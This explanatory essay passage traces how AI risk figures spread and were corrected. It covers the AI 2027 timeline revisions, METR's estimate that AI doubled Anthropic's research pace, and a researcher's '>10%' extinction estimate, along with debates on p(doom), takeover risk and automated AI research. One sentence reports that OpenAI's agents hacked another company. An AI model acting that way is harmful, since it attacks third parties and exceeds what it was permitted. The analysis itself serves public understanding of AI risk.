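Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days. They conceded several mistakes, paid titotal $500 and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, but later struck that out. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published later in 2025, reports that fixing the errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few smaller improvements, moved the median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon model with Lifland's settings. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30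 per cent.

One bug accounted for nine months of the shift. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of research by a factor that grew over time, for example from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, the factor should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06.

The group stood by the accelerating curve and said it should have given that curve a probability above 45 per cent. METR measures horizons against people, so the group argued that an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling can never produce. titotal had already objected that the curve takes the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump. The group's argument is a good reason to expect faster doubling at some point, but it does not show that the speed-up started in 2025 or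 that 10 per cent is the right rate.

Other readers partly agreed with titotal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance but thought that titotal's demand for a close match with past data went too far in places. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using such models while accepting much of the critique. Its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero when trying out the code. Probably the fairest description came from a commenter on titotal's post, who called the appendix a check that the group's views didn't contradict known trends and thought nobody should treat it as the source of those views. Lifland had hesitated to add a disclaimer, worrying that some readers would then dismiss the forecast altogether. In December 2025 the group added one, which warns that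 the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### The "delay"

The forecasters' dates also moved later over the same months. They recorded their dates most consistently for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, to 2030 in November, and to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of the corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. It later moved to 2035.

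At the end of December the group released a new model. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline for AI doom, in a story the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code by itself in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

These reports compared the old forecast's most likely year with the new model's central result, as the forecasters soon complained. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* adds that four newspapers mistook the default results on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. Comparing Kokotajlo's own medians for the same milestone shows a real delay of about two and a half years. A reader who compared 2034 with the 2027 in the title would have thought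 it was seven.

### Shorter dates in 2026

By February 2026 the group had compared the scenario's first year with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85 per cent.

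In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would take about 35 months, until March 2028. A later note on the same page raises the figure to 75 per cent using data up to July, which would mean the autumn of 2027. These percentages are less precise than they look, because averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75 per cent in February. The erroneous graph also affected the comparison, since METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had shown the public.

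METR had meanwhile revised the measure itself. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. New models kept up that pace. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5 (August 2025) at three hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) at twelve. (These are horizons at METR's usual 50 per cent success rate, so they are longer than the 80 per cent horizons in the forecast.)

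On 2 April the AI Futures Project brought forward its dates for an "automated coder", which had replaced the superhuman coder as its main programming milestone. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group gave two main reasons. Kokotajlo had cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

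The time horizon was becoming harder to use, however. Faster, Please! reported that Claude Mythos Preview had managed some tasks of about 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range, where METR calls its measurements noisy. For the August update the group therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In a simple version of the second, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the part of this factor above one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20:

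log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The inputs are based partly on self-reports from Anthropic's employees. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its small sample and how it framed the questions, among other problems.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* opens by saying that the group's timelines "haven't changed much". That was roughly true of Lifland, whose median for an automated coder moved from mid-2030 to January 2030. Kokotajlo's median moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, back into the year in *AI 2027*'s title, but this change appears only in the chart.

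### What METR saw at Anthropic

The largest revision came three months later, mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts, METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

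METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It based this estimate on an index that combines many test scores into one number. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this might be because the earlier Anthropic scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

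METR estimated that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this a guess. It thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but the public version leaves out the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been removed. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

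Outsiders can therefore check parts of the result. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. That supports METR's finding of a faster pace but provides little evidence about whether AI was doing the research. Tadepalli's calculation puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

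Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall AI progress would require researchers' labour to speed up about tenfold. Companies also make progress by adding computing power, so Cotra reasons that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. If experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because it allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup, but for the reasons METR gave in May, this is weak confirmation. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

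The exact figure matters because Anthropic's own rules set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

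### 2027 after all

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts, saying in the title that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". The forecasts concern a "superhuman AI researcher", a harder milestone than the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Now every author thought it likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down much.

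Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. That is close to what one gets by crediting AI with 80 per cent of the measured increase:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives 1.3 if it uses the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models. It gives about 1.45 if it uses the original 1.9 but credits only half of the increase to AI.

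In August, even the version of the forecasters' model with Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI's speedup of progress would reach 1.7 by November. The mismatch could mean that the model was wrong, that something rare happened, or that METR's new estimate is too high. The forecasters considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion. They then discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, and in those that remained, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date depends most heavily on the 1.7, but several of the others rely on recent trends that do not require METR's guess about AI's share.

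The group admitted that it had published in a hurry and that its modelling might contain errors. It used the forecast to argue for an urgent pause in frontier AI development.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
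| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

### Honest updating or unstable dates

A sympathetic reader can see this record as good forecasting practice. The authors published their code, paid people who found errors in it, graded their own predictions and moved their estimates both earlier and later as evidence came in. Their revisions were also small compared with their stated uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a shift of a year or two in the median is unremarkable. Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 in every recorded estimate from November 2020 to January 2026.

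A less sympathetic reader could argue that governments cannot plan around such dates. Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI left enough time to negotiate an international agreement that takes three years, but his median ten months later apparently did not. Some of the changes also came from correcting mistakes rather than from new events. Fixing mistakes in the time-horizon model moved its median by more than two years, about as far as Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved during the whole "delay". A model that assigns a probability under 4 per cent to something its developers accept three months later is a poor guide to the next three years.

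The record gives little support to any particular year, and the technical model has added less precision than its graphs suggest. There is more support for the claim that very capable AI could arrive within a few years, since even the corrected 2025 model gave about a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A government deciding whether to prepare would probably make the same decision at 30 per cent as at 55 per cent. titotal advised choosing plans that work under extreme uncertainty about dates. The AI Futures Project agreed, and added that such plans have to work if AGI comes soon.

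The evidence for the "delay" was also weak. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much after slightly overestimating that year's progress. November's change has a stronger basis in the measured pace of progress, but the part that credits AI relies on evidence that isn't public. The change could be reversed as quickly as the last one.

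### The four dates

The forecasters' later medians were available on the day the scenario appeared, and titotal's critique followed within about two months. Newspapers reported in January 2026 that the experts had postponed AI doom to the 2030s, but about three months later the forecasters began moving their dates earlier. Anyone who read only the January reports was misled about what the forecasters think now. Reports have repeated the November figures both carefully and carelessly. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his position", 2026), a Chinese report, gives METR's range and marks the 80 per cent as a guess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the finding may not extend to work without clear answers. The summary of the story from AP (2026) mentions only "around twice as quickly".

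| Claim | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors of AI 2027 expect superintelligence by about the end of 2027 | April 2025 | April 2025 | Later medians stated at publication; critique in June 2025 | Poor: newspapers still treated 2027 as a confident prediction in January 2026 |
| The authors have put off their forecast to the 2030s | January 2026 | January 2026 | Clarification the same month; earlier dates on 2 April, in August and on 10 November 2026 | Partial: 新智元 reported the November change within two days |
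| Anthropic is progressing twice as fast, mostly because of AI | 5 November 2026 | The same week | Range and guesswork stated at publication | Mixed: 新智元 and Lorica give the range, AP's summary does not |

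## The "more than 10 per cent" estimate of September 2026

One of the most widely repeated numbers of September 2026 was an Anthropic researcher's estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within a decade. Unlike the AI 2027 dates, which anyone will be able to check within a few years, this estimate can't be tested against events. Nobody would be alive to check it if AI killed everyone, and human survival would not show that the estimate was unreasonable, because most events with a 10 per cent chance don't happen.

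### The resignation and the reply

On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 110 million views when Axios reported on it that week. By 13 September it had 169 million, 28 times as many as an earlier resignation post by an OpenAI safety researcher, as paddo noted in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

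Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, replied with one within hours. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces the reply in full. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we" at Anthropic really did believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

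The "we" applies only to the belief that extinction could happen. The "more than 10 per cent" figure is Hubinger's own, and it is a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11 per cent or 60 per cent.

By the next day, Hubinger had clarified which AI systems he was worried about, but not where the 10 per cent figure came from. According to a BBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he considered the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about future systems that might improve themselves. The BBC noted that he did not explain how such systems would kill everyone.

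### How the wording changed

Some outlets repeated the estimate accurately. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the "more than", and tbreak said that the figure was a personal assessment and that it had found no Anthropic forecast with the same probability. Maxwell's headline for the local news site SFist changed "more than 10 per cent" to 10 per cent. The summary under it added "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. An estimate of the risk without safeguards should be higher than an overall estimate, which already allows for the chance that safeguards work.

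Fox Business called Hubinger a researcher in the headline on the page, but the browser tab title, which search engines often display, began "Senior Anthropic official admits" (McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). People admit things they know to be true, so "admits" made one employee's belief sound like a fact that the company had been hiding.

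The deadline also changed. The *Fortune* headline *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) fairly paraphrases Coxon's "end of the decade". Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, and The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* pointed out the difference. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but a few sentences later restated the claim as a greater than 10 per cent chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". The summary of paddo's post similarly has "over 10% this decade".

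Combining Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date makes the claim a good deal stronger. If the danger were the same in every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean a chance by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years away, of

1 − 0.9^(4.3 ÷ 10) ≈ 4.4%

The risk may vary from year to year, and someone who expects self-improving AI soon might think much of it falls before 2030. But Hubinger gave no figure for the risk before 2030.

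A Chinese translation made the opposite mistake with Coxon's words. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a critical history of the community around AI safety, quoted Coxon correctly. Two days later, Huxiu published a translation of that essay, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), which rendered "by the end of the decade" as 本世纪末, "by the end of this century". That moved the deadline from about four years away to more than seventy.

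Scribner (2026) weakened the claim in another way in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction within a decade. That phrase could describe a chance as small as one in a billion.

The coverage also changed the event being described. Semafor ran Chivers (2026) under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but the article covers a statement by Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. According to Axios, he added that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence. That would be a terrible outcome but not extinction, and "meaningful" does not specify a numerical probability.

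### The number in Washington

Politicians responded within three days. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wanted Washington to "wake up", that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and that Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

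None of these reactions depended on whether the right figure was 10 per cent or 3. They seem to have depended instead on people still working at the companies agreeing with Coxon in public. paddo explains the size of the audience this way, and on 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to timing. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July, and AI had just settled the Navier–Stokes problem, so many people were ready to take a warning seriously. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody can test how widely the posts would have spread without the number.

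### One name for several questions

AI researchers exchanged estimates of p(doom) for years before most of the public heard of them. Scribner's list includes estimates of about 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 99.99 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gives 10 to 20 per cent but told CNN that anyone offering such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

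These people are estimating different things. Some count only the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. Amodei's figure of 25 per cent, given to Axios in 2025, was for things going "really, really badly". Many of the figures also have no deadline.

Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80 per cent. He could hold that view and the newer "more than 10 per cent" estimate at the same time, because existential risk usually includes futures in which people survive without any say over what happens to them, and the older figure had no ten-year limit. Calling both figures his p(doom) is misleading because it suggests he has become far more optimistic. Lambert thinks estimating the chance of annihilation is useless,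 but credits Hubinger with naming a clear event. A colleague of Hubinger's had written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad.

Collections of p(doom) estimates are also a biased sample of opinion. The forum user bardoonii, who gathered estimates from AI safety podcasts and summarised them as "10 to 99%", conceded that people who reject the whole idea rarely appear on those shows. When they do, they dispute the premise instead of giving a number, so the range excludes them.

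### Against giving a number

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". A rain forecast draws on physics and long records, but AI has never caused an extinction, so p(doom) has no such record to draw on. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's.

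What they lack is a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which someone can count how often the event occurred. It is easy to find a reference class for human extinction, and hard to find a relevant one. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone* started from the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years. That gives a chance of extinction in any ten years of

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

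which is 10,000 times lower than Hubinger's minimum. The calculation is correct, but no other mammal has tried to build something cleverer than itself, and whether that matters is exactly what people disagree about. Shendruk uses a reference class too, when she remarks that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Anyone alive to count such predictions would find that all of them had failed, however large the danger had been.

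Gold, a software engineer, objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that journalists who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume that an expert has worked it out. Hubinger is an expert on how AI models behave, but no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain them without a made-up probability. Bryan Cantrill, whom Gold cites, worries about how fear spreads. In The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), he recalls announcing an imaginary computer virus to a room full of students as a prank, then failing to stop the panic.

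Suspicion of motives makes the problem worse. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Wright thinks there is some truth in the charge that AI companies play up the risk of catastrophe to make their products seem powerful. The charge is hard to apply to Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares two months before he would have owned them. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but a financial interest would not show that he is wrong or insincere.

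Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that even an accurate number would help much. He retells a story about planners at a computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Even an exactly right forecast could have failed them, because they needed to know that people would do their computing on laptops and games consoles instead of the company's mainframes. Similarly, a government cannot learn from the 10 per cent figure which danger to guard against.

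### For giving one

Defenders reply that people who avoid numbers make the same judgement but hide it. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, has long argued this about probabilities for one-off events in general. Coxon's "could" might mean one in a million or one in two, and readers can't tell which he meant. Hubinger's reply at least ruled out one in a million. Lambert's essay calls such estimates useless, but its claim that the chance of complete extinction is "so low it isn't worth discussing" is also an estimate, and readers can't compare it with Hubinger's.

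Gold's advice to warn people without giving a number has the same problem. A warning has to convey how worried the listener should be, and if the speaker doesn't say, the listener will guess from the tone.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a much higher figure. In Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, he puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, "not claiming precision". He uses the number to convey that several basic debates remain open and will probably stay open until it is too late to change course. This is a reasonable use of a number, though readers who see only "50%" will miss this meaning. Uncertainty alone cannot justify the figure, because not knowing the answer to a question does not make each answer equally likely. The 50 per cent has to come from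 Irving's arguments about what AI could do and want.

Decisions need some estimate, but often only a rough one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. On that view, a critic who shows that 10 per cent is unfounded has not shown that the danger is small enough to neglect. Whether a rough estimate is enough depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Testing a new model before release is worth doing even if the chance of extinction is one in a thousand. A worldwide halt to AI development would be a far greater sacrifice, including any cures it delayed, so the difference between one in a thousand and one in ten could determine whether a halt is justified.

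People who worry about AI disagree about whether p(doom) is a useful concept. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, lists "p(doom) from AI takeover" among concepts that are useful though not fully crisp, while lovre.pages.dev's *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* calls talk of a precise p(doom) "distracting at best". The critics are right that the number measures only the speaker's belief. Still, it is worth knowing what the head of alignment science at a leading laboratory believes, and the fault lies more in how people repeated his estimate than in his stating it.

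### A mathematician works through the arguments

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), an outsider to the debate, explains that he agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. He joined because he didn't know how worried to be, and he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

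Gowers describes the debate in layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that first occur to everyone, the next contains the standard replies, and the third contains replies to those replies. He admits that until recently his objections all came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 his main one was that an AI would need to have wants to want to kill people, and that it was unclear whether AI had any. The usual reply is that a chess program has no feelings about winning but still takes its opponent's pieces, so a system can pursue a goal effectively without wanting anything in the human sense. Anyone who still finds the objection persuasive then needs to answer this reply.

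This takes longer than quoting a percentage, but it lets readers find the layer at which they disagree and say why. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, took a similar approach in her talk *Will AI end everything?* She gives a number but spends most of the talk explaining how she got there. The most common feedback was that the talk helped listeners think about the question themselves instead of deferring to someone else.

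Gowers uses a small number of his own. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million:

0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million

This means a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Removing 0.1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk would save only a tenth as many. The result is the same for any original risk of at least 0.1 per cent, but it depends on the institute making that much difference, which would be extremely hard to verify.

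### What could count as a correction

Simply surviving until 2036 would correct very little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the right figure for the decade is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives, that person's confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50 per cent to

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.9) ≈ 53%

Only extreme estimates are easy to refute this way. Someone who had given 99 per cent by 2036 would have been almost certainly wrong.

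A better argument can correct a p(doom) sooner. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, publicly raised an estimate that had stood at 3.38 per cent about a year before. The two decimal places are absurd, but the method is open to inspection. Robins had considered eleven claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", at least one of which has to be true if AI is not going to cause doom. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all eleven fail is

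0.9^11 ≈ 31%

Raising each chance to 20 per cent reduces the result to 9 per cent. Critics can therefore dispute the claims one at a time, which they can't do with Hubinger's figure. But the calculation in Robins's first article came to around 37.5 per cent, which seemed far too high, according to *My P(doom) is 17.42%*. The published figure was 3.38 per cent, about one-eleventh of that, so it came mostly from a feeling about the answer rather than from the eleven claims.

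Hubinger's estimate also conflicts with a forecast from a project that Harford describes. The project involves Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and uses AI systems to predict losses caused by AI, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5 per cent. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the chance of a billion deaths by 2050 must be at least as high as the chance of extinction by 2036. Nobody can consistently accept both estimates, though this does not show which is wrong. For 2030, the systems give a chance of under 0.5 per cent, no more than a twentieth of the figure that Shendruk mistakenly attributed to Hubinger.

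The smaller losses in Tetlock's project offer a third way to check the estimate, because people will be around to observe them. A forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 30 unrelated events should see about three of them happen. If those figures are right, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that none will happen (0.9^30), so seeing none would be decent evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. Hubinger has not published such forecasts alongside his estimate, and doing so would make it easier to judge.

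A good record of forecasting smaller losses would still be indirect evidence about a forecaster's extinction estimate, just as accurate forecasts of test scores could not show who was right about human-level AI. Two forecasters could agree about the next billion-pound accident and disagree about extinction if one of them thinks self-improving AI would be a different kind of danger.

### The four dates

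Hubinger made his clarification about current models within about a day. The errors in the deadline appeared after the correct wording was public, and the original posts were enough to correct them.

| Claim | Publication | Wide spread | Correction | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | 8 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Clarification about current models by 9 September; none for the number itself | Partial: Maxwell and the BBC reported the clarification at once |
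| The same chance by 2030, or "this decade" | 13 September (paddo) and 16 September (Shendruk) | Unclear | Already available in Hubinger's post | None visible: both pages keep the wrong date |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the century | 18 September (Huxiu) | Unclear | Already available in Duncan's essay of 16 September | None visible |

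## How long the corrections took and who noticed them

In the eight cases, corrections came from a few hours to more than two and a half years after a number had spread. The table lists twelve numbers from these cases, from the shortest lag to the longest. Most had several corrections, so the table dates the one that most changed the number's meaning, a choice that is partly a matter of judgement. "Already in source" means the original document stated the limit that people later overlooked. The table omits outside estimates of Claude's training compute because nobody can say when they spread.

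| Number | Spread | Corrected | Lag | Kind of correction | Size and direction | Old figure still repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | 9 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 | About a day or less | Scope, mostly already in source | Number unchanged; existing models called low-risk | Yes, sometimes with the wrong deadline |
| $6 million to train a leading model | 27 January 2025 | 27 to 31 January 2025 | Up to 4 days | Scope, already in source | Higher, with no agreed total | Sometimes, without its limits |
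| Half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of extinction | March 2023 | May 2023 | 2 months | Scope, already in source | Weaker: half of those who replied | Yes, in older essays |
| Superintelligence by about the end of 2027 | April 2025 | June 2025 | 2 months | Scope, already in source; code errors | Later, by about two years in one model | Yes, in January 2026 |
| Chatbots make pandemic viruses accessible to novices | By autumn 2023 | November 2023 | At most 5 months | Scope, already in source | Weaker: no comparison group | Sometimes, without its limits |
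| A data centre could use 1,000 times the residents' water | May 2025 | November 2025 | 6 months | Unit error | 1,000 times lower | In copies already sold |
| AI slows programmers by 19 per cent | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 months | Scope, already in source; better data | Reversed: probably a speed-up | Yes, in July 2026 |
| Human-level AI by 2047 | January 2024 | December 2024 | 11 months | Scope, already in source | 2040 to 2116, depending on the question | Yes, in October 2025 |
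| 3 watt-hours per chatbot query | By 2024 | February 2025 | About a year | Better data | Ten times lower | Unclear after April 2025 |
| Chatbots give no significant help towards a biological weapon | Early 2024 | May 2025 | About 15 months | Better data | More help, on a planning test | Partly; some papers give the models' age |
| Training one model emits as much as five cars | Mid-2019 | April 2021 | 22 months | Scope; better data | 88 times lower for the search it described | Yes, in nine of 100 articles on ChatGPT |
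| 27 years until AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | January 2024 | September 2026 | 32 months | Events | 24 years sooner | Too early to tell |

The median lag is about seven months. For seven of the twelve numbers, though, the relevant limitation was in the source from the first day. To correct these readings, someone only had to read the source and tell others what was in it.

Except for the water comparison, the other numbers could not be corrected until someone produced new information, such as Google's own data or a mathematical proof. Any reader could have checked the water comparison by division.

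Specialists usually noticed corrections before the general press did, though some of them also went on repeating old figures.

### Overshooting, and the direction of the errors

Several corrections introduced new mistakes, such as the $1.6 billion price for DeepSeek's model, the claim that only 4 per cent of researchers answered the extinction question, METR's supposed 18 per cent boost and the seven-year "delay" in the AI 2027 forecast. In each case people applied the new figure, like the old one, to something it did not measure. The 4 per cent claim went uncorrected for about 30 months, although the claim it was meant to correct had been popular for only two months.

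Seven of the twelve corrections made AI look less dangerous, less advanced, less harmful to the environment or harder to build. Three went the other way: the programmers' slowdown, the finding of no significant biological uplift and the forecast for mathematics. The correction to 2047 went both ways, and the "more than 10 per cent" estimate did not change.

Each of those three was a fair reading of the evidence when it came out, or at least an honest forecast, and AI then improved. Most of the exaggerated numbers, by contrast, had a flaw that a careful reader could have found at once. Reassuring numbers about what AI can do are therefore likely to look sound for longer, because they can't be corrected until a better model exists.

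### Citations after a failed replication

Apart from the count of 100 press articles on ChatGPT's energy use, there is little systematic evidence on how corrections to AI numbers spread. There is more evidence in psychology, where researchers have repeated many well-known experiments since about 2012 and often failed to get the original result. These failures let researchers check whether other scientists then stop citing the original.

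Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose four cases in which the replication was far stronger than the original study, with a sample 23 to 211 times larger. One was ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs out with use. The original experiment found a very large effect in 67 participants, but the replication found almost none in 2,141 participants across 23 laboratories. The researchers read 604 articles that cited the original studies before or after the replications and classified each citation as favourable, unfavourable or neither.

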